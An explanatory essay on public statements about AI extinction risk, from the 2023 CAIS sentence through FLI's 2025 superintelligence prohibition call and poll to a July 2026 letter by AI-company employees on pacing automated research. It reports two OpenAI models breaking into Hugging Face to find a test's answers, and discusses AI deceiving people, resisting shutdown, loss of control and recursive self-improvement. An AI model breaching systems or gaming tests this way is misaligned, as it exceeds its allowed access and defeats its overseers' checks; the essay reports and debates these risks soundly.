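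The phrase "from AI" does not specify how AI would cause extinction. At the time, CAIS divided AI's dangers into eight categories. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) lists several, including chemical weapons designed with AI, personalised disinformation, complete dependence on machines, and artificial minds that people can no longer control. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarises four ways, recently set out by Bengio, in which an AI's goals might come to conflict with humanity's interests. A malicious person could give the system a harmful goal, or a well-meaning person could specify a goal badly. The system could also adopt subgoals that achieve its target at too great a cost, or competition between systems could favour selfish ones, as evolution does among animals. A signatory might find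 only one of these routes plausible, or have another in mind.

The sentence also doesn't give a date. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, in a response that Schneier quotes with approval, supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent harms deserved more weight. They were guessing about the signatories, and at least one of the most prominent had changed his mind. Hinton had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Even a distant danger can also call for early work if the work takes decades, which was roughly Hendrycks's point about pandemics.

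"Mitigating" the risk could mean a ban, a licensing system or a few more safety researchers, and an executive who is racing to build the technology can honestly claim to be doing the last of these. "Should be a global priority" commits signatories to a little more, because it implies that one company or country can't deal with the matter alone. But this is only one priority among others, and the statement doesn't specify who should do the work.

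The word that caused the most trouble was "alongside", which puts AI on the same list as nuclear war but does not make the two dangers equal in size or likelihood. CAIS blurred this distinction in its own press headline, and newspapers then reported that AI was "on a par" with nuclear war. Hendrycks was also blunter in interviews than in the text. "AI poses serious risks of human extinction," he told Australia's ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*. Tim Wu, a former White House adviser on technology, said that the harms of AI were clear but not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". He gave that interview the week before the launch, so he was objecting to an existing comparison that was stronger than the one the signatories endorsed.

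### Who signed and who stayed away

More than 350 people had signed the statement by its launch. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review counted 38 signatories from DeepMind. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Bart Selman also signed, though he had said in 2015 that an AI takeover was not much of a worry.

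CAIS had also recruited people from outside computer science and the West. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. They included a former president of Estonia, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, professors of climate science and a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben whether he was drawing attention away from climate change. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

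Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did anyone in Meta's leadership. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did not sign either, although some of their senior staff did. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory of the pause letter, was also absent, and some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that CAIS had not asked him because he was too controversial. Most of these absences are hard to interpret without knowing who was invited. LeCun's is easier to interpret because he had often said in public that he thought such fears were misplaced.

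Campaigners still use the signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of its rating of AI companies, lists the four Anthropic leaders who signed. This is fair, because the indicator covers what leaders have said in public. *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, goes further and uses the statement to support its claim that hundreds of top scientists fear AI could "overpower and wipe out humanity". Many of them do, but Schneier signed without believing it, and others may have had a pathogen in mind rather than a machine takeover.

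### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

Critics questioned the signatories' motives on the day the statement came out. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Although the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told the magazine by email, "They mean well. Most of them," he also compared the industry to someone shouting "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing.

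One version of the charge is that warnings of extinction help sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors like powerful products. Brian Merchant had argued in the Los Angeles Times in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy. The editors of *Nature* wrote in June, in an editorial that Price quotes, that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

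Other critics thought the companies wanted more regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that CAIS's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for rules. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funders. Facebook had already set a precedent by asking for regulation and then gaining a say when officials wrote it. A columnist in The Telegraph explained that regulation can help a dominant company because it can afford heavy compliance costs that may put a new competitor out of business.

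These accusations are hard to reconcile, since *Nature* accused the companies of trying to escape regulation and *The Telegraph* accused them of seeking it. They are compatible if a company wants strict rules for whoever builds the next large model and light ones for the products it already sells. Altman's conduct is the best evidence that anyone wanted this. He had told the US Senate that AI needed regulation, he supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models, and a week before the launch he and two colleagues proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, before partly backing down.

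Altman's behavior looks bad, but a sincere person could have acted the same way. Someone who believed that future systems might kill everyone and that present ones were mostly harmless would also want tight control of future systems and resist heavy rules on present ones. So Altman's record shows that the warning suited him, but not whether he believed it. It is also very little evidence about the other 350 or so signatories.

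Most of the signatories were academics, as defenders of the statement pointed out in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, and a professor gains nothing when OpenAI sells more subscriptions. Some signatories worked in both academia and industry, such as David Silver, who was at DeepMind and University College London. But Bengio, Russell and the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto did not run AI companies, and Hinton had just resigned from Google. One participant replied that professors might have their own motive, because signing a statement about the distant future lets them avoid changing anything about the harms they contribute to now. That's possible, but the participant offered no evidence for it, and it is a much weaker motive than a share of a company's profits.

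The missing signatures also count somewhat against the marketing theory. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all had AI to sell in 2023, so their chief executives might have signed too if talk of extinction were good advertising. Perhaps companies with large existing businesses had more to lose from public alarm than OpenAI did.

Defenders could also point out that the statement contains no proposed rule, so it can't be a request for a favourable one. But in Meyer's view, this lack of detail attracted people like Altman and Amodei, because it let them promote the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. He was right that they gave up very little by signing, unlike an executive who signs a demand to stop training, so their signatures are poor evidence of willingness to act.

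Price warns against dismissing experts because of their supposed motives, which he thinks is a common way for institutions to ignore bad news. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in freezing weather. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. Price allows that motives matter when they affect the credibility of the advice. They plainly do for the chief executives, but a reader who discarded every signature from a company would still have to explain why Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many other professors signed.

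### The replies in kind

DAIR reissued the statement that Gebru and her co-authors had written against the pause letter. It fit the CAIS text less well, because much of it was about FLI's claims and outlook, and CAIS had made only one claim. But its central argument, that regulators should concentrate on what companies were already doing, still applied. Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

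The most direct answer came from BCS, the British professional body for computing. In an open letter in July 2023, BCS denied that AI is "an existential threat to humanity" and predicted that it would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". BCS asked for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation", and hoped that "Coded in Britain" would become a mark of quality worldwide.

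BCS began inviting signatures on 7 June, eight days after the CAIS launch. By 14 July it had 1,374, according to BCS's *AI open letter signatures* (2023). That is almost four times as many as the CAIS statement had at launch, but we can't tell from the totals which view was more common among experts, because CAIS chose people for their prominence, while BCS drew on a much broader group that included health service managers and officials of other professional bodies. BCS's list names only signatories who agreed to appear, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs a charity that encourages girls into science.

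The two texts are also closer than they look. BCS denies the threat in its letter's first clause, and nobody who agrees with that clause should sign the CAIS sentence. But the letter's prediction of a good outcome depends on getting "critical decisions" right, and it does not describe what happens if we get them wrong. BCS also asks governments for more than CAIS did. Headlines such as the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* left out the condition, much as headlines had overstated "alongside". The same BBC article puts "existential risk" in quotation marks when it describes the pause letter, although FLI had not used the phrase in the body of that letter.

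BCS, which sets standards for computing professionals, also had a stake in regulation. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. If a stake in regulation is enough to discredit a warning, it should discredit this reassurance too. A better objection to both is that neither offers any evidence. Parmar also said the letter showed that the technology community did not believe in "evil robot overlords", but the extinction statement did not mention them.

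*Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems. Price objected that they could not have assembled enough expertise to rule the danger out. He argued that the burden of proof is unequal, since wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. That is a good argument for studying the risk, but it doesn't settle how much money or attention to move away from other problems, which is what most of the critics cared about. Price accepts that such choices are unavoidable and would prefer one research community that works on both extinction risk and AI's present harms.

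### What governments did with it

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter within days and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He added that he had stressed to AI companies the importance of guardrails.

The White House was more guarded. A few months earlier, its press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. When a reporter asked about the CAIS statement, she replied that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI before it could seize the opportunities. CAIS described a change of tone in its newsletter and cited the administration's new research plan, which called for work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence. But the newsletter came out only about a week after the statement, and governments take far longer than that to draft a research plan, so the plan is better evidence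 that some officials were already interested.

In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union address. Its brevity helped, because a politician can quote 22 words in full but not a 600-word letter. Quoting it also didn't oblige her to do anything. The EU's AI law was already well under way and dealt mostly with other risks.

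Britain then hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November. The declaration governments agreed there mentions "catastrophic" harm but not extinction. After the meeting, four British national academies, including the Royal Society, called for action on both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Just over four months earlier, *Nature* had called for less talk of existential risk.

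The statement's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, which all came within about six months of one another. It at least made it respectable for politicians to mention extinction, which is close to what CAIS had set out to achieve, but it didn't propose anything for them to do. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the world was "not yet taking the steps that are needed", and that companies had become so powerful since 2023 that they were harder to regulate. He now asked for an immediate international slowdown or pause, and said that getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them would be worthwhile if nothing less drastic worked.

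## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement is 30 words long, almost as short as the CAIS sentence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, but not Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who both signed the CAIS sentence in 2023.

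### The sentence and its preamble

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The prohibition would not cover other AI, and the statement's short preamble opens by praising AI tools that could bring health and prosperity. The preamble also notes that many leading companies hope to build superintelligence in the coming decade.

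Extinction appears in the statement's preamble but not in the sentence that people sign. It comes last in the preamble's list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security, and FLI introduces it with the word "even". Signing the CAIS sentence consistently requires believing that AI poses some risk of extinction, but a person could sign this one out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. In principle, someone who thought superintelligence perfectly safe could also sign it because the public had not agreed to its development.

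In the preamble, FLI also borrowed the Center for AI Safety's aim of creating common knowledge. But FLI wanted people to know how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, not just how many took the risks seriously. Such opposition is closer to a willingness to act than to a belief about risk.

Reporters gave extinction very different weight. The Daily Beast reported in its first sentence that the signatories feared "potential human extinction". TIME covered the launch without using the word "extinction", as did Nolan (2025) in the Fortune article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*.

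The definition of superintelligence also varied. The preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but FLI's own press release refers to "most cognitive tasks", and Nolan wrote of AI that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. An AI system might beat people at most tasks years before it beat them at nearly all, so the wording could affect when a prohibition began to apply.

### A coalition chosen for breadth

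FLI kept the statement minimal so that very different people could sign it, according to TIME. The signatories include Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The AI scientists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

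The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names five Nobel laureates. Hinton is the only one whose prize was for work on neural networks. The others are the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 peace prize.

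The list of signatories is weak evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, since some of them, such as Prince Harry, know no more about that than most people do, but it is better evidence of political support. Politicians would find it hard to dismiss the statement as one party's cause, and an admiral or a pastor can't sensibly be accused of advertising their own products, as the CAIS signatories were.

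The range of signatories also makes it harder to know what they are worried about. Hardin quotes 11 signatories from outside FLI, and only two of them mention extinction. Both attribute the fear to other people. Russell attributes it to the technology's developers, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, attributes it to AI researchers. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies would "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make a fortune from advertising. He was complaining about existing products, which a ban on superintelligence would leave on the market.

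The signatories didn't agree on what they were asking for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". FLI's newsletter that month was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

Futurism's *Steves Unite* named Altman, Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, among the notable absentees. Altman and Amodei are the most informative cases because they had signed a similarly short text in 2023 that made no demand. Their absence this time suggests that the demand put them off, though competition between their companies had also intensified since then, and FLI may not have asked them to sign.

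One serving OpenAI employee, Leo Gao of the technical staff, signed at launch. He was asking for a prohibition on his employer's stated aim, since Altman had described OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company". By the end of the month FLI also had signatures from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from two AI executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. Gao was blunter in July 2026, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted him comparing a coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

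The number of signatures grew quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and TIME reported more than 700 at launch. The Daily Beast reported over 2,000, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was announcing more than 15,000. Zvi, who signed, saw 32,214 when he wrote about the statement, and FLI staff counted almost 65,000 by the end of October. FLI later displayed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The latest total in FLI's list of open letters is 134,015, roughly four times the pause letter's. Most people signed through a public form after the launch, so the growth is a better measure of FLI's reach than of expert opinion.

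FLI's newsletter dates the launch to 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) went online early that day. Two other FLI pages give different dates. The list of open letters has 22 September 2025, and the press release has 27 March 2026.

### The poll: 64% against 5%

FLI released a poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the sample to match the national population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

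The main result comes from a question about how "superhuman AI" should be developed. Bryson Gillette labelled respondents "not bought in" if they answered "never", or only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. It labelled respondents "bought in" if they preferred normal business processes or the fastest possible development, and labelled a middle group "ambiguous".

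| Position on superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming control and safety | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

The approximate figures come from subtracting one published number from another, so rounding could put them a point out.

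The comparison of 64% with 5% counts both cautious answers but only one of the two permissive ones. Counting both permissive answers makes it 64% against 16%, which is still lopsided. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% as supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". But a respondent who thought companies were already following normal business processes could reasonably have picked the answer about those processes as the status quo.

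Tegmark stretched the figure further when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who had not chosen the fastest option, including the undecided and people content with normal business processes.

The 64% figure also doesn't quite measure support for FLI's statement, because nearly half of this group said superhuman AI should never exist. They would presumably welcome a prohibition but object to the terms for lifting it. FLI's summary of the poll mentions them, but Hardin left them out of the press release. Nolan and TIME then both told readers that 64% wanted to wait until superintelligence was provably safe and controllable.

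The wording may also have pushed people towards caution. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description gave both sides, citing "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and respondents then rated six of each. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, they gave their overall position only after these ratings, when even people who had never considered the subject had spent several minutes thinking about how it might go wrong.

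Respondents rated extinction about the same as the other risks. Sixty-six per cent called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, the same share as for AI becoming impossible to control and five points more than for the lowest-scoring risk. Oddly, 23% called extinction a *bad* reason. Some of them may have thought it too unlikely to matter. Others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and chosen "very bad" to describe extinction itself.

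Some other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support, so at least some of them must have supported both.

Bryson Gillette also found more caution among people who knew more about current AI. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were not bought in, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score may partly reflect attention to the risks.

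### Who decides, and who enforces

FLI did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which fields they should come from, or which public has to agree. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and that "we did", though FLI had asked 2,000 Americans. One of Zvi's readers doubted that fire, the printing press or the mobile phone would have passed the same test, and saw the statement as an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. None of those inventions could plausibly have escaped human control, so a stricter test for superintelligence isn't absurd. But the reader was right that a condition nobody can measure might never be met.

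The most persistent critic was Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who is now at the Foundation for American Innovation. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Ball considers some form of superintelligence very likely in under 20 years. Ball argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that stopping them would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, which he thinks would be worse.

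Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi found this hard to reconcile with Krishnan's view that even human-level AI is a long way off, since a ban on superintelligence would then hardly affect anyone for years. Zvi also denied that the only choices were a race and a world authority. Another defender of the statement pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without a world authority.

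Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. The "until proven safe" part bothered him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that FLI included the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best guide to what enforcement might involve. The institute considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. The proposal starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join, under threat of sanctions if necessary. The coalition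 would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Enforcing those limits means finding the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. The coalition would also have to restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise people could train increasingly capable systems within the same limit. The halt might last for decades.

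This would affect ordinary AI development immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computation. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits, end the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the present course creates more of that risk. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

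Their plan supports Ball's claim that a workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. It also doesn't fit Zvi's expectation that any reasonable version would leave AI development mostly alone for the next few years. A looser ban is conceivable, but regulators would need to recognise before a training run started that it might produce superintelligence.

Defenders of the statement replied that it was never meant to be a law. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people can first declare a shared value, so that everyone knows others hold it, and then work out specific plans. Kokotajlo agreed that the statement was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Aguirre told TIME that real change would require regulation, but that what was missing for now was "people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud".

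This is a fair defence of publishing a short text, but it limits what the signatures can be cited for. They show that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but not that those people support chip inspections or a US–China council. A campaigner who cited them as support for either policy would be making the mistake Ball warned about.

Ball told Wiblin that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds. A petition with 134,000 names looks like such an impulse, although Ball opposes the ban it calls for. He debated the ban with Tegmark, who supports it, on Shapira's programme *Doom Debates* in November 2025.

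### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next major statement, in March 2026, asked for far more and did not mention extinction. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, a coalition wrote it over several workshops, met in New Orleans to ratify it and launched it on 4 March, though FLI's list of open letters gives the date as 24 March. FLI recruited individuals and, this time, organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies.

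The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, the first of which is that "Humanity must remain in control". The third prohibits superintelligence until scientists agree that it *can* be done safely, whereas the October 2025 statement required them to agree that it *will* be. The new condition is weaker, since a scientist might believe that a careful developer could do it safely and still expect the actual companies to be less careful. Other principles cover monopolies, chatbots that exploit children, labels for AI-made content, and criminal penalties for some executives.

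The declaration addresses parts of existential risk without using the term. One principle forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Another rules out systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. The Asilomar principles of 2017 asked only for strict controls on self-improving and self-copying systems.

Extinction more likely disappeared because of the coalition than because of FLI's October poll, whose respondents had rated extinction as highly as loss of control. A teachers' union can campaign on children and jobs without taking a view on whether AI might kill everyone. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, endorsed the declaration. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, also endorsed it.

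Organisations can bring members and money to a campaign, but they also have their own positions to protect. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, attached a supplement supporting the "spirit" of the principles and endorsing the five headings. It added its own demands, such as stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and did not mention superintelligence. Project Liberty Institute wrote that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

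The size of the list is also a poor guide to the coalition's strength. An early version, published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes a Beijing law firm and a Christian school alongside the national unions, and lists the French Center for AI Safety twice.

That poll of 1,004 likely voters, on 19 and 20 February, found 69% in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it, with 9% against. Respondents rated almost the same proposal as the October statement's, so the poll is a closer measure of support for the statement than the October poll was. The rise from 64% to 69% is weak evidence that support had grown, since both the question and the population had changed.

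Voters also chose between two policy packages, preferring the first by 80% to 10%. It combined human control with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, while the second combined speed with light rules and reliance on markets. A voter who wanted chatbots kept away from children but had no opinion on superintelligence would naturally choose the first. FLI also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states to take the subject beyond Washington and Silicon Valley.

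The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* has since gathered 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. Suleyman, who did not sign the October 2025 call, is now among its most prominent signatories. He has therefore endorsed a text that would prohibit superintelligence, although signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, according to the declaration.

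## The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies, asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to help make it possible to slow AI development. At about 160 words, it is far shorter than FLI's pause letter but long enough to include an argument, unlike the one-sentence CAIS statement. Its signatories all worked for companies that build advanced AI, whereas those FLI had recruited nine months earlier included a prince and several religious leaders.

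A week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios.

### Why automated research worries them

AI researchers think of a change to a model, write the code, run an experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Once AI systems do most of this themselves, they are in effect designing and training their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The companies had already automated some of this work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote in a comment on the statement that models did more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Alex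 Cloud, also at Anthropic, had gone from writing code to writing none within a year.

The signatories fear that companies will build new models faster than they can test them. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and needs two months to test each one properly. If each model halves the time needed to build the next, the gap between models shrinks to three months and then to about six weeks, and a new model arrives before the company has finished testing the last one.

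That example is invented, and real progress may differ. A shortage of chips could slow it, and AI could speed up the testing too. Joseph wasn't sure "if or where it tops out". The signatories acknowledge in the letter that the effect is hard to predict.

Speed is more dangerous if the systems are also misaligned, meaning their goals or behaviour differ from what their developers intended. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) points out that misalignment may not show until a system has more autonomy. By then, a misaligned system might be building the next one. David Krueger, who suggested the one-sentence format in 2023, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that wasn't clearly aligned.

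### One request, several hedges

In the shared text, the signatories warn of a real risk that AI's capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They don't describe what would follow this loss of control, and the words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear. People who expect anything from a run of expensive security breaches to extinction could therefore sign it.

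The signatories make a single request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nearly every part of the request is mild, and for now it would require only preparation. The government would not have to lead the effort, which would produce tools without itself slowing development. "Pace" could mean slowing down a little or a lot, and the signatories write only that society "may need the option".

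They ask for government help because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer a world in which they all slow down to one in which they all race. But racing looks better to each company whatever the others do, since it would take the lead if they slowed down and fall behind if they raced and it didn't, so they all race. Companies have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down unless they can check it, and an agreement among themselves might conflict with antitrust law, as the Google researcher Stephanie Chan noted in her comment.

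The signatories do not specify the tools. Some experts told Nolan that they had in mind something like nuclear arms control, with verification on both sides. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi mentions a finding that people can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if they have enough information about how it ran. An inspector might use that to check a company's account of what its chips were doing. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wanted any system to be based on measured risk, not arbitrary thresholds. She warned that a badly designed system could do more harm than good, and gave this as one reason to start early.

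### Who signed and who organised it

The first signatory is John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, followed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although none of Meta's leaders had signed the CAIS statement. Other signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Zvi noticed that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

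Dean Ball, the most persistent critic of FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, had since joined OpenAI and also signed the letter. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be "negligent". In 2025 he had feared that enforcing a ban would take a world authority, but he now thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China. He was defending a much weaker request than the one he had attacked, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about a ban.

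The number of signatories rose past 1,171 to 1,224 by the time Zvi wrote about the statement the next day. Willison (2026) saw 1,324 on 2 August, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had signed by then. *Pacing the Frontier*, a launch-day copy of the site by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has the best breakdown by company, with 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Andrew Trask compared similar counts with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is rough because the Google signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud.

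Those shares are small, but the other 96% did not necessarily disagree. Some employees may not have seen the statement before it came out, and Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff.

Of the original 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous. The public has to trust the organisers that these people exist and work where the list says they do. The anonymous signatures suggest that some employees still saw a risk in signing by name, even though Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more tentative. It wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work. Meta declined to comment.

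Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Encode campaigns for AI laws and helped pass one in Illinois that requires outside audits of the largest developers' safety practices. The signatures belong to individuals, but Altman told reporters that OpenAI, one of the companies that any pacing would restrict, had helped shape the wording. The request also closely resembles research published in June in which Anthropic argued that the world lacked the tools to pace automated development deliberately.

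### The comments beneath the text

Seventy signatories had added public comments in a personal capacity by the end of launch day. Some barely supported the statement. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

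The shared text never mentions extinction, but other signatories added comments below it that show far greater fear, including of extinction. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made "catastrophic or existential risks" much more likely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared opposing a superintelligence to a chess game that people would lose, except that "the game won't be chess". An anonymous Google employee did not want a world in which their children "are wiped out".

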